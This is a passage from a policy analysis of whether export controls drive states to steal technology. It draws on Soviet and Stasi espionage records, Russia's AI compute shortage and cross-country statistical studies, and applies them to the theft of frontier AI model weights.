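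Spying can raise or lower r. If China thought there was a 60 percent chance that the United States was holding back, it would race. A reliable report from inside an American company might raise that estimate to 80 percent, leading China to stop racing, or lower it to 20 percent, making China more certain that it should race. Either way, China would need research plans and test results more than weights. If the Americans discovered the spying, they would have less reason to believe that China was holding back.

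Stealing the weights would also be an unreliable way to keep up. If AI did speed up its own development, China would start with an equal model but soon fall behind again, because it would have far fewer chips to run automated researchers on. Chip controls therefore weaken the motive to steal by making a stolen model less useful, but they also strengthen it by adding to the fear of falling behind. A desperate government might find sabotage more effective than theft.

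### What war games can and can't tell

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and companies such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. Stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves across the games. The losing side in a race often used military action to keep the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Players found it easier to nationalize the AI industry in China than in the United States.

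The games show that people who take the incentives of a race seriously readily think of theft, but they are weak evidence about what the Chinese government would do. The designers built the game around a race to transformative AI, so every session starts from the assumption that Chan disputes. A player who steals a model risks a worse position on the board, but doesn't risk sanctions, prison or the end of a career. Sessions averaged under five hours, which left little time for the rivalries between ministries that slow real decisions. The findings also come from three facilitators' recollections, which an outside expert collected in a structured way, and "most common" isn't based on a count of thefts per game. The last session took place in July 2024, before Chinese companies were publishing models only a few months behind the frontier. Players might steal less often now that they could download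 something nearly as good.

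## Soviet theft under Western export controls, and Russia today

The Soviet Union was unable to buy its rivals' technology for four decades, so its history is better evidence than war games of what a government might do in that position. Soviet records show what the government ordered its spies to steal, how often they succeeded and what the results were worth. Russia is again cut off from Western technology, but it has far less industry than the Soviet Union had to put stolen technology to use.

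### CoCom and the computer limits of 1974

Soon after the Second World War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. They coordinated the restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began with arms and gradually added advanced civilian goods with possible military uses. CoCom was nonbinding, as The Foreign Service Journal (2025) points out, and the Soviet Union often managed to divide its members. In the most notorious breach, the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, the Soviet Union obtained $17 million worth of Japanese machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. One estimate put the damage at $30 billion, but it was based on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

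The closest Cold War equivalent of today's chip controls was an American limit on computer sales. Weiss recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that he ran the White House study behind it, which assumed that the Soviet Union would spend its scarce foreign currency on the most powerful computers, also the most useful for nuclear weapons design and cryptography. In March 1974 President Nixon therefore let companies sell somewhat faster computers, but banned sales of the largest ones and restricted the know-how for making them. Soviet engineers had to design large computers themselves, with whatever help spies could provide.

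That limit can't have started the spying. The Soviet leadership had set up Directorate T, a KGB unit for scientific and technical intelligence, in 1970. Soviet spies had taken industrial technology from Germany in the 1920s and atomic bomb secrets from the United States in the 1940s. Friendlier relations in the 1970s also made theft easier. Soviet delegations toured American companies and laboratories from 1972. About a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing wore shoes coated with adhesive to pick up metal samples.

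The controls affected how the Soviet Union acquired particular items. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a state committee spent scarce foreign currency on Western technology that it could buy legally. When it could not get something by open or legal means, it asked the intelligence services to steal it. This is good evidence that export bans led to some thefts. It doesn't show how much the Soviet Union would have stolen without the bans, because a government short of foreign currency also had reason to steal things it was allowed to buy.

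### How ministries ordered stolen technology

Design bureaus in 12 Soviet industrial ministries wrote requests for Western documents or single pieces of equipment. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) compiled the requests into a list and gave items a priority and a spending limit. It assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the trade ministry and other civilian bodies, or allied services in Eastern Europe. Afterward the ministries reported what they had saved, and the VPK sent yearly totals to the Soviet leadership.

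This account comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA directed the assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985). The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls and had reason to make the Soviet effort look formidable. But many of the figures come from the Soviet ministries themselves, and not all of them make the effort look impressive.

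In the early 1980s, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The VPK assigned the request to the trade ministry and the KGB, which obtained one. Soviet engineers copied its design, saving several hundred person-years of work. The VPK also approved more than 200,000 rubles, or about $560,000, for documents on American antimissile research.

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors met about a third of them, fully or in part. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents they acquired each year were unclassified. But Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 90 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials rated most significant.

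The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. Over the same period, the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, or 2.5 billion in total. It probably spent much less than that, since most requests went unmet, but the savings alone hardly made the program good value for money.

Saving time was a more important benefit. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years. Designers saved up to two years on projects that were already well advanced. The Soviet Union still took about as long as before to field a new weapon, but the weapon was more sophisticated.

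### The Farewell documents

Western governments learned how large the effort was mainly from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected. Vetrov photographed about 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's arm abroad. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981.

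Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, about twice the share in the 1985 assessment. One possible explanation is that Weiss's figure covers several years, though Weiss doesn't say what period it covers. The assessment's figure covers all collectors in a single year, and unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the open requests every year, they would have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, of any year's list after three years.

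Vetrov also supplied a list of what the KGB still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the United States supply altered versions of those items that would look genuine but later fail. Altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline. Weiss expected the scheme to work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviet Union would then distrust everything its spies had stolen. A state that stole an AI model would similarly worry about hidden triggers. Weiss calls the scheme a great success that the Soviets never detected, but he is not a neutral judge because he proposed it.

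NATO governments also used the documents to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Line X's operations in Europe collapsed, but by then Directorate T had been stealing for more than a decade.

### Why copied chips didn't close the gap

Soviet engineers copied Western chips closely. Their version of Intel's 8080A processor even kept the equivalent of the American part number so that nobody would confuse it with another chip. But a design was of little use without a factory that could make the chip, so a separate Soviet program acquired manufacturing equipment in bulk, often through illegal trade. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, it acquired more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics.

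Copying also became harder as chips grew more complex. The 1985 assessment warned that reverse-engineering might soon run into problems, because engineers copying newer chips would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fit together and master the processing steps. It predicted that the Soviet lag in microelectronics would widen.

Theft does not seem to have closed the Soviet Union's gap with the West in computing. Weiss puts the lag in computers and microelectronics at more than ten years when Directorate T began its work. Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, later put it at 15 years. The Soviet Union never obtained a supercomputer design that it could build. The lag might have been even longer without theft, but we can't tell from these figures.

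### What East German spying was worth

Records from East Germany allow a better estimate. The Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. It holds 189,725 entries from 2,968 informants for 1968 to 1989. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) left out the first two years and the last, for which the records are incomplete, and assigned most entries to 16 industries by keyword. They combined these with figures on each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labor and equipment.

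For each industry, they tested whether a larger inflow of stolen information came before a narrowing of West Germany's productivity lead over the next three years:

change in log gap = β × inflow + γ × patent gap + δ × initial log gap + industry effect + year effect

The inflow is the amount of stolen information relative to the industry's output. Patents stand in for each country's own research. The last two terms control for anything constant about an industry and anything that affected all industries in the same year. The estimated β was −0.049 (standard error 0.013), so the gap tended to shrink when more information was stolen. An inflow one standard deviation larger narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF (2022), an American technology think tank, reports that the figure is 7.3 in the version published in 2020.

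The Stasi may have spied hardest where East Germany was about to fall behind or catch up anyway, which would distort the estimate. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only changes in spying that the Stasi was less likely to have chosen. One version relied on informants who were already in place in 1970, and another on productive informants who stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects. They also compared West Germany's productivity with that of 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's material, and found no similar effect.

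Even so, theft made only a modest difference to the economy as a whole. In 1989 West Germany was about 2.9 times as productive as East Germany. The 2017 version estimates that without the spying it would have been about 3.1 times as productive, which means East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been about 6 percent lower. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the published version, puts that figure at 13.3 percent. The estimate depends on the details of the method, but in both versions theft came nowhere near closing the gap.

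In electronics, theft slowed the growth of West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany but did not stop it. More than 100,000 of the entries concerned the industry, yet West German productivity rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Without the spying, it would have reached about 6.6 times.

Most of the benefit came from the few items that evaluators rated "very valuable", which made up only 2.8 percent of those they assessed. Stolen information helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers there could make use of it.

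### Whether controls or theft changed East German behavior

Glitz and Meyersson describe East German spying as largely a response to Western trade restrictions, but the timing fits only loosely. The flow of information to the Stasi had been falling until it turned upward in 1979, and it peaked at 15,658 items in 1988. CoCom began tightening its rules faster only after Reagan took office in 1981. East Germany's leaders had also decided in the 1970s to become a world leader in computing, which gave the Stasi another reason to collect more.

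They also tested whether theft made up for missing trade. If it did, stolen information should have helped most in industries where East Germany imported much less, relative to output, than West Germany. The effect was about the same regardless of the size of that gap. But total imports are a crude measure of export controls, and the test measured how useful the information was, not how hard the Stasi worked to get it.

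There is better evidence that theft displaced domestic research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents in the following three years, while West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company that copies a Western product may have nothing new to patent even if its engineers are busy. But the historian Kristie Macrakis also concluded from Stasi files that East Germany spent more and more on stealing technology while its own innovation suffered. According to OODA Loop, Meyersson describes espionage as "a way to keep up" rather than to lead.

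Macrakis considers the program a failure in the end. East Germany's best-known target was the one-megabit memory chip. The head of the Carl Zeiss Jena company requested documents and samples in November 1986, and Stasi informants delivered chip technology in 1988. Macrakis argues that East German espionage stopped making progress when it reached this kind of advanced computing. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the case of one of the Stasi's most capable spies to argue that the service wasted considerable time and money.

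Glitz and Meyersson disagree with Macrakis about the program as a whole, and value its benefits in 1988 at around 7.3 billion West German marks. The foreign intelligence branch had an operating budget of about 31 million marks a year, counting East and West German marks together. That comparison leaves out what companies spent on using the material, and it can't include research that East Germany never did. Still, the program could have been profitable even if most operations were a waste, because a few valuable items produced most of the gain.

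### What carries over to AI

The East German case applies most clearly to algorithmic insights, the know-how for building an AI model. Like Stasi reports on a chemical process, these insights help only engineers advanced enough to apply them. Its results suggest that a country close to the frontier, such as China, would gain more from stolen know-how than one far behind it.

A country with weak engineering can benefit more easily from stolen model weights than from a stolen chip design, because it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. A Soviet designer copying an Intel chip needed a factory to make the copy before it was of any use, whereas a state with stolen weights needs chips to run them and may already own enough for small uses.

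A state that stole a frontier model would not benefit from it for long. Soviet military systems still used a copy of the Intel 8080A a decade after the original came out, and the F-18 documents saved about five years of work. A stolen frontier model might be only three to seven months ahead of a free one. The VPK could leave a request on its list for several years and still get something useful, but a state that took that long to steal a particular model would get an obsolete one.

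Free models are also the biggest difference between the two periods. Soviet collectors gathered plenty of unclassified documents, but no American company gave them a working chip nearly as good as its newest. Moonshot and Zhipu now give away models nearly as good as their newest.

China may not neglect its own research as East Germany did, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely for customers and would keep trying to improve on a stolen model. East German state enterprises faced no such pressure. A stolen model would be more likely to displace research in a country where a few state-backed companies dominate AI, as they do in Russia.

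### Russia's shortage of computing power

Russia has had no new American chips since 2022, except smuggled ones. Its supercomputers date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and run on older Nvidia chips, according to Bryanski's *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia, which is hungry for advanced US chips*. It doesn't make advanced chips of its own. Its chipmakers' most ambitious goal is to reach a manufacturing standard by 2030 that is roughly 25 years behind today's best, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

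Smuggling has also become harder. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that imports of AI servers without the manufacturers' consent have fallen sharply from the thousands. Russian data centers of all kinds have a combined capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 30.9 in China and 50.4 in the United States, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. Electricity is also short, and the Moscow region now expects to add 66 megawatts of data center capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199.

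In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, and Sberbank, its largest bank. The sites held about 11 percent of the country's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The attacks put all three of Yandex's supercomputers out of service, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Specialists expected that cleaning soot from the machines could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years, but they based this on the cooling design rather than an inspection.

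These machines were small by American standards even before the attacks. When Yandex announced them in 2021, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips together, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Russian companies have looked for chips in China, with little success so far. VTB, a large Russian bank, began testing Chinese AI chips in the spring of 2026, according to Channel 24's *Навіть чіпи замінили на китайські* (2026), but one of its executives said importing them on an industrial scale was difficult. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May to discuss the country's most advanced chips, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Huawei can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so a Russian buyer would be competing with ByteDance and Alibaba.

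Kazakhstan may be a better prospect. Freedom Holding, one of its largest financial companies, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. President Vladimir Putin has signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centers abroad with the security services' permission. But the new American rules on remote access also restrict this route, and running stolen weights in a foreign data center would be risky.

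More chips alone would not make Russia a competitor in AI. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, told the New York Times that a serious attempt would cost several billion dollars or even tens of billions, and that Russian businesses don't have the money (UNIAN, *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*). Many skilled engineers have also left the country because of the war.

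### Free models and the gain from a stolen one

Putin wants "sovereign" Russian AI, but Russian companies are reluctant to depend on it alone. According to Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), the state oil company Rosneft said it was technically impossible to meet a proposed requirement that only Russian companies develop and train models, using Russian data. Developers can instead adapt Chinese open-weight models. T-Bank, a Russian online bank, has published models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Such use is hard to measure because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately.

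These free models greatly reduce what Russia could gain from theft. A frontier model might be years ahead of anything Russia could train alone, but the best model Russia can get without stealing is probably a Chinese one. Stealing a frontier model would therefore gain Russia about as much as China, three months of general progress or six to seven months in cybersecurity, and Russia has far fewer chips to run the model on. Russia could gain slightly more than China if Chinese companies keep stronger models for their own government.

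Russia could not use a stolen model to run a nationwide AI service, but a small cyber unit could still find one useful. Based on the estimate for a Chinese team, a unit with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s could make about 125 attempts a day at AISI's simulated network attack.

Russia might also steal a model to trade it. East European services often stole for Moscow in return for economic concessions, and Russia could similarly offer China a copy of an American model in exchange for chips. There is no public sign of such a deal, and China might prefer to steal models itself, but the prospect of a trade would give Russia a reason to take a model that it could barely use.

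### Russian espionage and the missing evidence

Russian intelligence services are capable of breaking into technology companies. In *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), the National Counterintelligence and Security Center called Russia an aggressive and capable collector of sensitive American technology. It attributed this collection to Russia's weak economy, loss of skilled workers and military modernization. All three motives predate the near-total export ban of 2022. The center's examples included intrusions into dozens of American energy companies in 2017, which may have served to prepare for sabotage as well as to steal technology.

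In January 2024 Microsoft, a company central to AI, disclosed that hackers had read some of its senior leaders' email, apparently to find out what Microsoft knew about the hackers themselves. The American government links them to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft later said that they had also reached some of its source code. The breach showed that they could get into a leading American technology company, but nothing Microsoft disclosed suggests that they were after AI models.

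There is almost no public evidence that Russia has tried to steal frontier weights. This is partly because Russian companies could make little large-scale use of a stolen model, and because the war gives intelligence services more urgent targets in Ukraine and NATO countries. A bigger reason is that a free Chinese model is good enough for most purposes.

The absence of evidence of theft is hard to interpret because outsiders can see so little. Directorate T ran a worldwide program for 11 years before American officials had documents to prove it, and Weiss recalls intelligence officials dismissing early warnings for lack of evidence. A theft to help Russian industry would be hard to hide for that long, because outsiders would notice a sudden improvement in Sberbank's GigaChat or Yandex's models, but a cyber unit running a stolen copy on a few dozen chips might leave no public trace.

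## Statistical studies of export controls and espionage

Statistical studies compare many countries, some under export restrictions and others not, to help estimate how much a restricted country would have stolen if it could have bought the technology freely. Soviet and East German records can't show this for those two countries. States under export sanctions appear to spy more on the countries that imposed them, but it is much harder to tell whether they spy because of the sanctions or because of the rivalry that led to them.

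### Yoo and Lee's comparison of countries

Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, studied every directed pair of about 194 countries from 2001 to 2020. Each pair has a possible spy and a possible victim, so Chinese spying on the United States is counted separately from American spying on China. The full sample has 747,716 cases, each covering one pair in one year. For each case, Yoo and Lee recorded whether the possible victim had export sanctions on the possible spy, and the number of known cyberespionage incidents.

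Their standard model uses 711,044 of the cases and has this form:

expected incidents = exp(0.927 × sanctions + 4.937 × rivalry + other terms)

Sanctions and rivalry each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Sanctions therefore multiply the expected number of incidents by exp(0.927), or about 2.5. The other terms allow for earlier spying, cyber capacity, armed conflict, internet use, democracy, the similarity of the two economies, and anything that affected all countries in a given year. Yoo and Lee repeated the test in several ways:

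| Version of the test | Cases | Sanctions multiply incidents by | Rivalry multiplies incidents by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 711,044 | 2.5 | 139 |
| Only cases with complete data | 510,244 | 2.6 | 102 |
| Only neighbors and pairs with a major power | 68,422 | 2.9 | 30 |
| Different incident data | 788,244 | 2.0 | 23 |

The multiplier for sanctions hardly changes from row to row, but each estimate is imprecise. In the standard model, the 95 percent range is about 1.2 to 5.4, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Rivalry matters far more than sanctions in every version.

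The enormous figures for rivalry are partly a product of the data. The incident database behind the first three rows covers only operations between active rivals, according to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Spying between friendly countries therefore counts as zero. About 264 of the database's 433 incidents (61 percent) are espionage, spread over more than 700,000 cases. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States were the most active states, so the result depends heavily on a few hostile relationships, most of which involve sanctions.

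For the last row, Yoo and Lee used EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which has 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024 and isn't limited to rivals. They counted only data thefts, but included those by companies and other private groups as well as states. Sanctions still roughly doubled the number of incidents. This is the best evidence that the link isn't just a result of using rivals-only data, though some of these thefts had nothing to do with governments.

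### The two-stage method and its instruments

Yoo and Lee knew that hostility could cause both sanctions and spying, and tried to remove its influence with a method called two-stage residual inclusion (2SRI). It works as follows:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to be under export sanctions from each other country in a given year. The estimate used the previous year's sanctions, how often the two countries voted alike at the United Nations, how much each depended on trade with the other, and how democratic they were.
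2. They subtracted this estimate from what happened. If sanctions had a 30 percent chance and were in place, the difference, called the residual, is 0.7.
3. They added the residual to the model of spying. If some unmeasured event, such as a diplomatic crisis, had caused both unexpected sanctions and more spying, the residual should pick up its effect.

The method works only if the first step includes an instrument, a variable that affects spying solely by making sanctions more or less likely. Yoo and Lee used the previous year's sanctions, United Nations votes and trade dependence as instruments, and none of them clearly qualifies. The previous year's sanctions reflect hostility that usually continues into the next year. Countries that usually vote against each other are often hostile too, and hostile countries have reason to spy on each other with or without sanctions. Trade dependence could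 also encourage spying directly, since a country may want to copy what it has to import.

The residual's estimated effect on spying was 0.201, with a standard error of 0.741. Yoo and Lee take the lack of a clear effect as a sign that hidden causes didn't distort their result, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large distortion in either direction. Because the instruments are doubtful, even a precise estimate near zero would not have ruled it out.

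Yoo and Lee also chose not to give each pair of countries its own baseline, citing research that such baselines can bias results when past events influence later ones. As a result, their estimate partly compares different pairs, such as North and South Korea with Brazil and Norway. A finding of more spying within sanctioned pairs therefore doesn't establish that a given country spied more after it came under sanctions.

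### China and North Korea

Yoo and Lee's two case studies each follow one country over time, which addresses the question more directly. They argue that Chinese spying turned toward technology after June 2007, when the United States tightened controls on exports to the Chinese military. The intrusions of 2006 and 2007 mostly targeted the State Department, Congress and senior officials. From 2008, hackers linked to China sought technology, including data on the F-35 fighter and drones. After the chip controls of 2022, one Chinese group reportedly stepped up its attacks on American semiconductor companies.

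The sequence fits their theory, but their statistical model counts the F-35 theft as spying by a country that was not under sanctions, because the sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017. Counting China as restricted from 2007 would probably have raised the estimated effect, so how one country is classified could noticeably change the result.

Recorded incidents of Chinese spying fell sharply in 2016, after the Chinese and American presidents agreed in September 2015 not to support the theft of intellectual property through hacking. Skeptics think China may only have become harder to catch. If the fall was real, diplomacy reduced the spying while export controls stayed the same.

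Theft can lead to tighter export controls. In October 2018, the United States put the Chinese memory-chip company Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and organizations that American exporters need a license to supply. Two days later, prosecutors charged Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a clear case of a listing driven by theft. Researchers who simply match sanctions to spying can easily mistake such a case for evidence that restrictions cause theft.

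North Korea's case suggests that restrictions alone don't produce much cyberespionage. The United States has restricted exports to North Korea since 1955, and the United Nations has restricted missile technology since 2006, yet North Korean cyberespionage was rare until 2012. It grew quickly after the Security Council tightened the rules in 2013. Over the next few years, North Korean hackers stole blueprints for the F-15 fighter and internal documents on nuclear power plants. Yoo and Lee quote Kim Jong-un's 2013 call to "break through the blockade", but he was calling for more varied foreign trade, not spying.

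North Korea's hackers may simply have become good enough by then. William Akoto, a political scientist at American University, argues that states keep up cyber operations only after they have paid high start-up costs and built capable units (American University, *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft*, 2026). The nuclear program is another possible cause. It created a need for foreign technology, and a nuclear test led the Security Council to tighten its rules again in 2016.

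### Spying between similar economies

American University's *William Akoto, Who spies on whom?* (2024) compares countries by the complexity of what they produce, and finds that economic cyberespionage between two countries becomes less likely as the difference grows. The proposed explanation is that a country gets the most from secrets its own industries are advanced enough to use. Stolen information likewise helped East German industries most where they were already close to West Germany's level.

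Akoto, in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, writes that similarity between two countries' advanced industries predicts spying better than one country's dependence on the other's exports does. For example, hackers stole trade secrets from the American solar panel maker SolarWorld in 2012, and Chinese companies then developed competing products. China was building its own solar industry and wanted to beat SolarWorld, rather than replace a product it couldn't buy.

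Yoo and Lee also tested similarity and found weaker support for it. In their standard model, a one-point difference in an index of economic complexity is associated with about 26 percent fewer incidents, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the data that include private thieves, the figure is 21 percent and statistically significant. Similarity may therefore matter more to companies that steal from competitors than to intelligence services, which also want things their country's industry can't use. The two studies use different models, so the weaker finding doesn't refute Akoto's result.

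Akoto also argues that cutting trade could make theft worse. Officials in both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration presented tariffs partly as a response to Chinese cyber theft. Akoto contends that trade barriers leave the technological rivalry in place and push Chinese intelligence agencies to work harder to get what China can't buy. Akoto's historical examples are South Africa, which secretly obtained nuclear weapons technology under sanctions in the 1980s, and Israel, which covertly sought military technology under arms embargoes in the 1960s.

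This argument is reasonable, but the similarity study doesn't test it, because the study measures how alike two economies are, not what happens when one stops selling to the other. Its main finding could support the opposite prediction. If export controls held China's industries back, they would become less like America's, and Chinese spying should eventually fall. For Akoto to be right, the urge to steal what has become unavailable must outweigh that effect, at least for some years. The historical examples show only that isolated states sometimes steal, and both involve weapons, which states try hard to get despite great expense and risk.

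### Rivalry as the cause of both

Yoo and Lee take rivalry into account, but only as present or absent. The United States and China were rivals in both 2002 and 2020, although their relations were far worse by 2020. Differences in how bad relations are between rivals could produce Yoo and Lee's main result even if sanctions had no effect.

Intense rivalry could lead to both sanctions and spying, so rivals with sanctions between them could spy more even if the sanctions had no effect. Suppose 50 pairs of intense rivals have six spying incidents each, and 50 pairs of mild rivals have one each. Governments impose sanctions in 40 of the intense rivalries and 10 of the mild ones, and the sanctions do not change the amount of spying. The 50 pairs with sanctions then have 40 × 6 + 10 × 1 = 250 incidents, or five each. The 50 pairs without sanctions have 10 × 6 + 40 × 1 = 100 incidents, or two each.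 Pairs with sanctions therefore have 2.5 times as much spying, the same multiple that Yoo and Lee found. Their adjustment for earlier spying would remove some of this distortion in real data, but probably not all of it.

A more convincing test would compare products that the United States restricted with similar ones that it nearly restricted. The 2007 rule on exports to the Chinese military makes this possible, because American officials first planned to cover 77 categories of physical goods, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses those 18 as a comparison group to study research by Chinese companies. If Chinese hackers had targeted American makers of the restricted goods more often than makers of goods in the 18 dropped categories, the rivalry between the two countries could not explain the difference,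 because it was the same for both groups. Yoo and Lee could not make that comparison because they counted incidents by country, not by product.

Even that test would have a weakness, because officials decided what to drop mainly by how useful each product was to the military, and spies probably choose targets the same way. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) shows this overlap in 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American companies. Of the industries targeted, 88 percent make goods with both civil and military uses, compared with 47 percent of all industries. Semiconductors were the most frequent target. Thieves may want these goods because they are restricted, or for the same reasons that governments restrict them.

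### Only discovered operations count

A sanctioning government may also be better at finding spies, or more willing to name them. If a country detected 10 percent of intrusions before it imposed sanctions and 25 percent afterward, recorded spying would rise 2.5-fold even if the real amount stayed the same. American enforcement did change in this way. In 2018, a year after China entered the sanctions database as a target, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which gave priority to investigating technology theft that benefited China. The initiative brought prosecutions rather than reports of cyber intrusions, but other officials and security companies were also paying more attention to China.

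Differences in detection could also distort the comparison in the other direction. A state under sanctions might take more care to hide its spying, because another scandal could bring harsher measures. Yoo and Lee acknowledge that successful operations can stay hidden for years and that companies often keep quiet about intrusions to protect their reputations or share prices. Nobody knows whether sanctioned states are better or worse than others at avoiding discovery, so researchers can't correct the figures.

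The data probably miss the most valuable thefts most often. A company that notices an intruder copying a large file has a chance to stop it, but if the company doesn't notice, the theft isn't counted.

### What thieves gain and victims lose

Kao and Tadepalli examined whether states benefit from what they steal. Across 164 espionage cases from 1995 to 2024, they found large losses for the victims but no clear gains for China, which was the suspected beneficiary in 129 cases. The thieves succeeded in 126 of the 164.

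Researchers compared each victim of theft with other companies in the same industry before and after the theft began. Within five years, the victims' revenue was about 40 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Their research spending fell by a similar amount, but more slowly, and that estimate is less certain.

Thieves may choose companies that are about to decline anyway, so Kao and Tadepalli also looked at 38 failed attempts. In one, a technical director at the paint maker Valspar downloaded trade secrets before leaving for a job at a Japanese competitor's Shanghai office, but was arrested before handing them over. Companies did not lose revenue when the theft failed, which makes it more likely that theft caused the losses where it succeeded. There were too few failed attempts to be confident that research spending differed between the two groups.

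Exports show a similar pattern across whole industries. Ten years after the first theft, American exports of the affected products were about 40 percent lower. That is a surprisingly large drop for the theft of one company's secrets, but Kao and Tadepalli point out that thieves struck many industries repeatedly and usually chose a leading company. There is no sign that China gained the foreign sales that American companies lost. Chinese exports of the same products fell at first and only later recovered, while Chinese exports rose in industries where the attempted thefts had failed.

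The thefts may still have benefited China. A Chinese company might use stolen technology to replace imports, which would raise its sales at home and leave exports unchanged. A government under export controls would value that. Export figures also don't measure military or intelligence benefits. *Buried in the Ground* (2026), by William Akoto and Trey Herr of American University, makes a related point about victims, for whom strategic harm and damaged reputations are hard to measure in money.

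Many of the thefts were not committed for a state. Some of the culprits wanted to start their own companies, and in most cases Kao and Tadepalli couldn't identify who benefited. The study is therefore better evidence of how theft affects a company than of what a government gains by ordering it.

The losses were largest in industries that spend little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that companies in slow-moving industries depend on a few established secrets, while those in fast-moving ones would soon have replaced what they lost. They don't rule out other explanations. Leading AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models every few months, so the theft of a single model might hurt them less than these averages imply. The theft of algorithmic insights that stayed secret for years would more closely resemble the study's more damaging cases.

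### Research at home and suppliers elsewhere

The 2007 rule that Yoo and Lee connect with Chinese hacking also appears to have increased Chinese research. Liu and colleagues found that affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90 percent, and their total imports of those goods fell by 55 percent. The same companies increased their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, compared with companies that had imported the 18 dropped products. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

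The increase in research spending is less certain than the increase in patents. When Liu and colleagues matched the affected companies with very similar ones, research spending still appeared to rise, but the increase was no longer statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues also considered whether the companies were patenting copied technology. They looked at patents that the Chinese authorities had granted and found that these rose too. Since Chinese law doesn't allow patents on inventions that are already public, they conclude that copying doesn't explain the increase. This rules out copies of published foreign patents, but not patents based on stolen trade secrets, which aren't public. Some of the extra patents could therefore come from the hacking that Yoo and Lee describe. If so, theft and research would have grown together, unlike in East Germany, where theft seems to have displaced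 research.

Findings differ on whether the newer controls led Chinese companies to spend more on research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, followed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2022 and found that those on the Entity List did not increase their research spending. Earlier studies had reported an increase, but they often measured research spending as a share of a company's assets, which rises if the assets shrink. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that the assets of companies on the list fell by 36 percent. After a fall of that size, research spending that had equaled 10 percent of a company's assets would equal almost 16 percent, even if the company spent no more than before.

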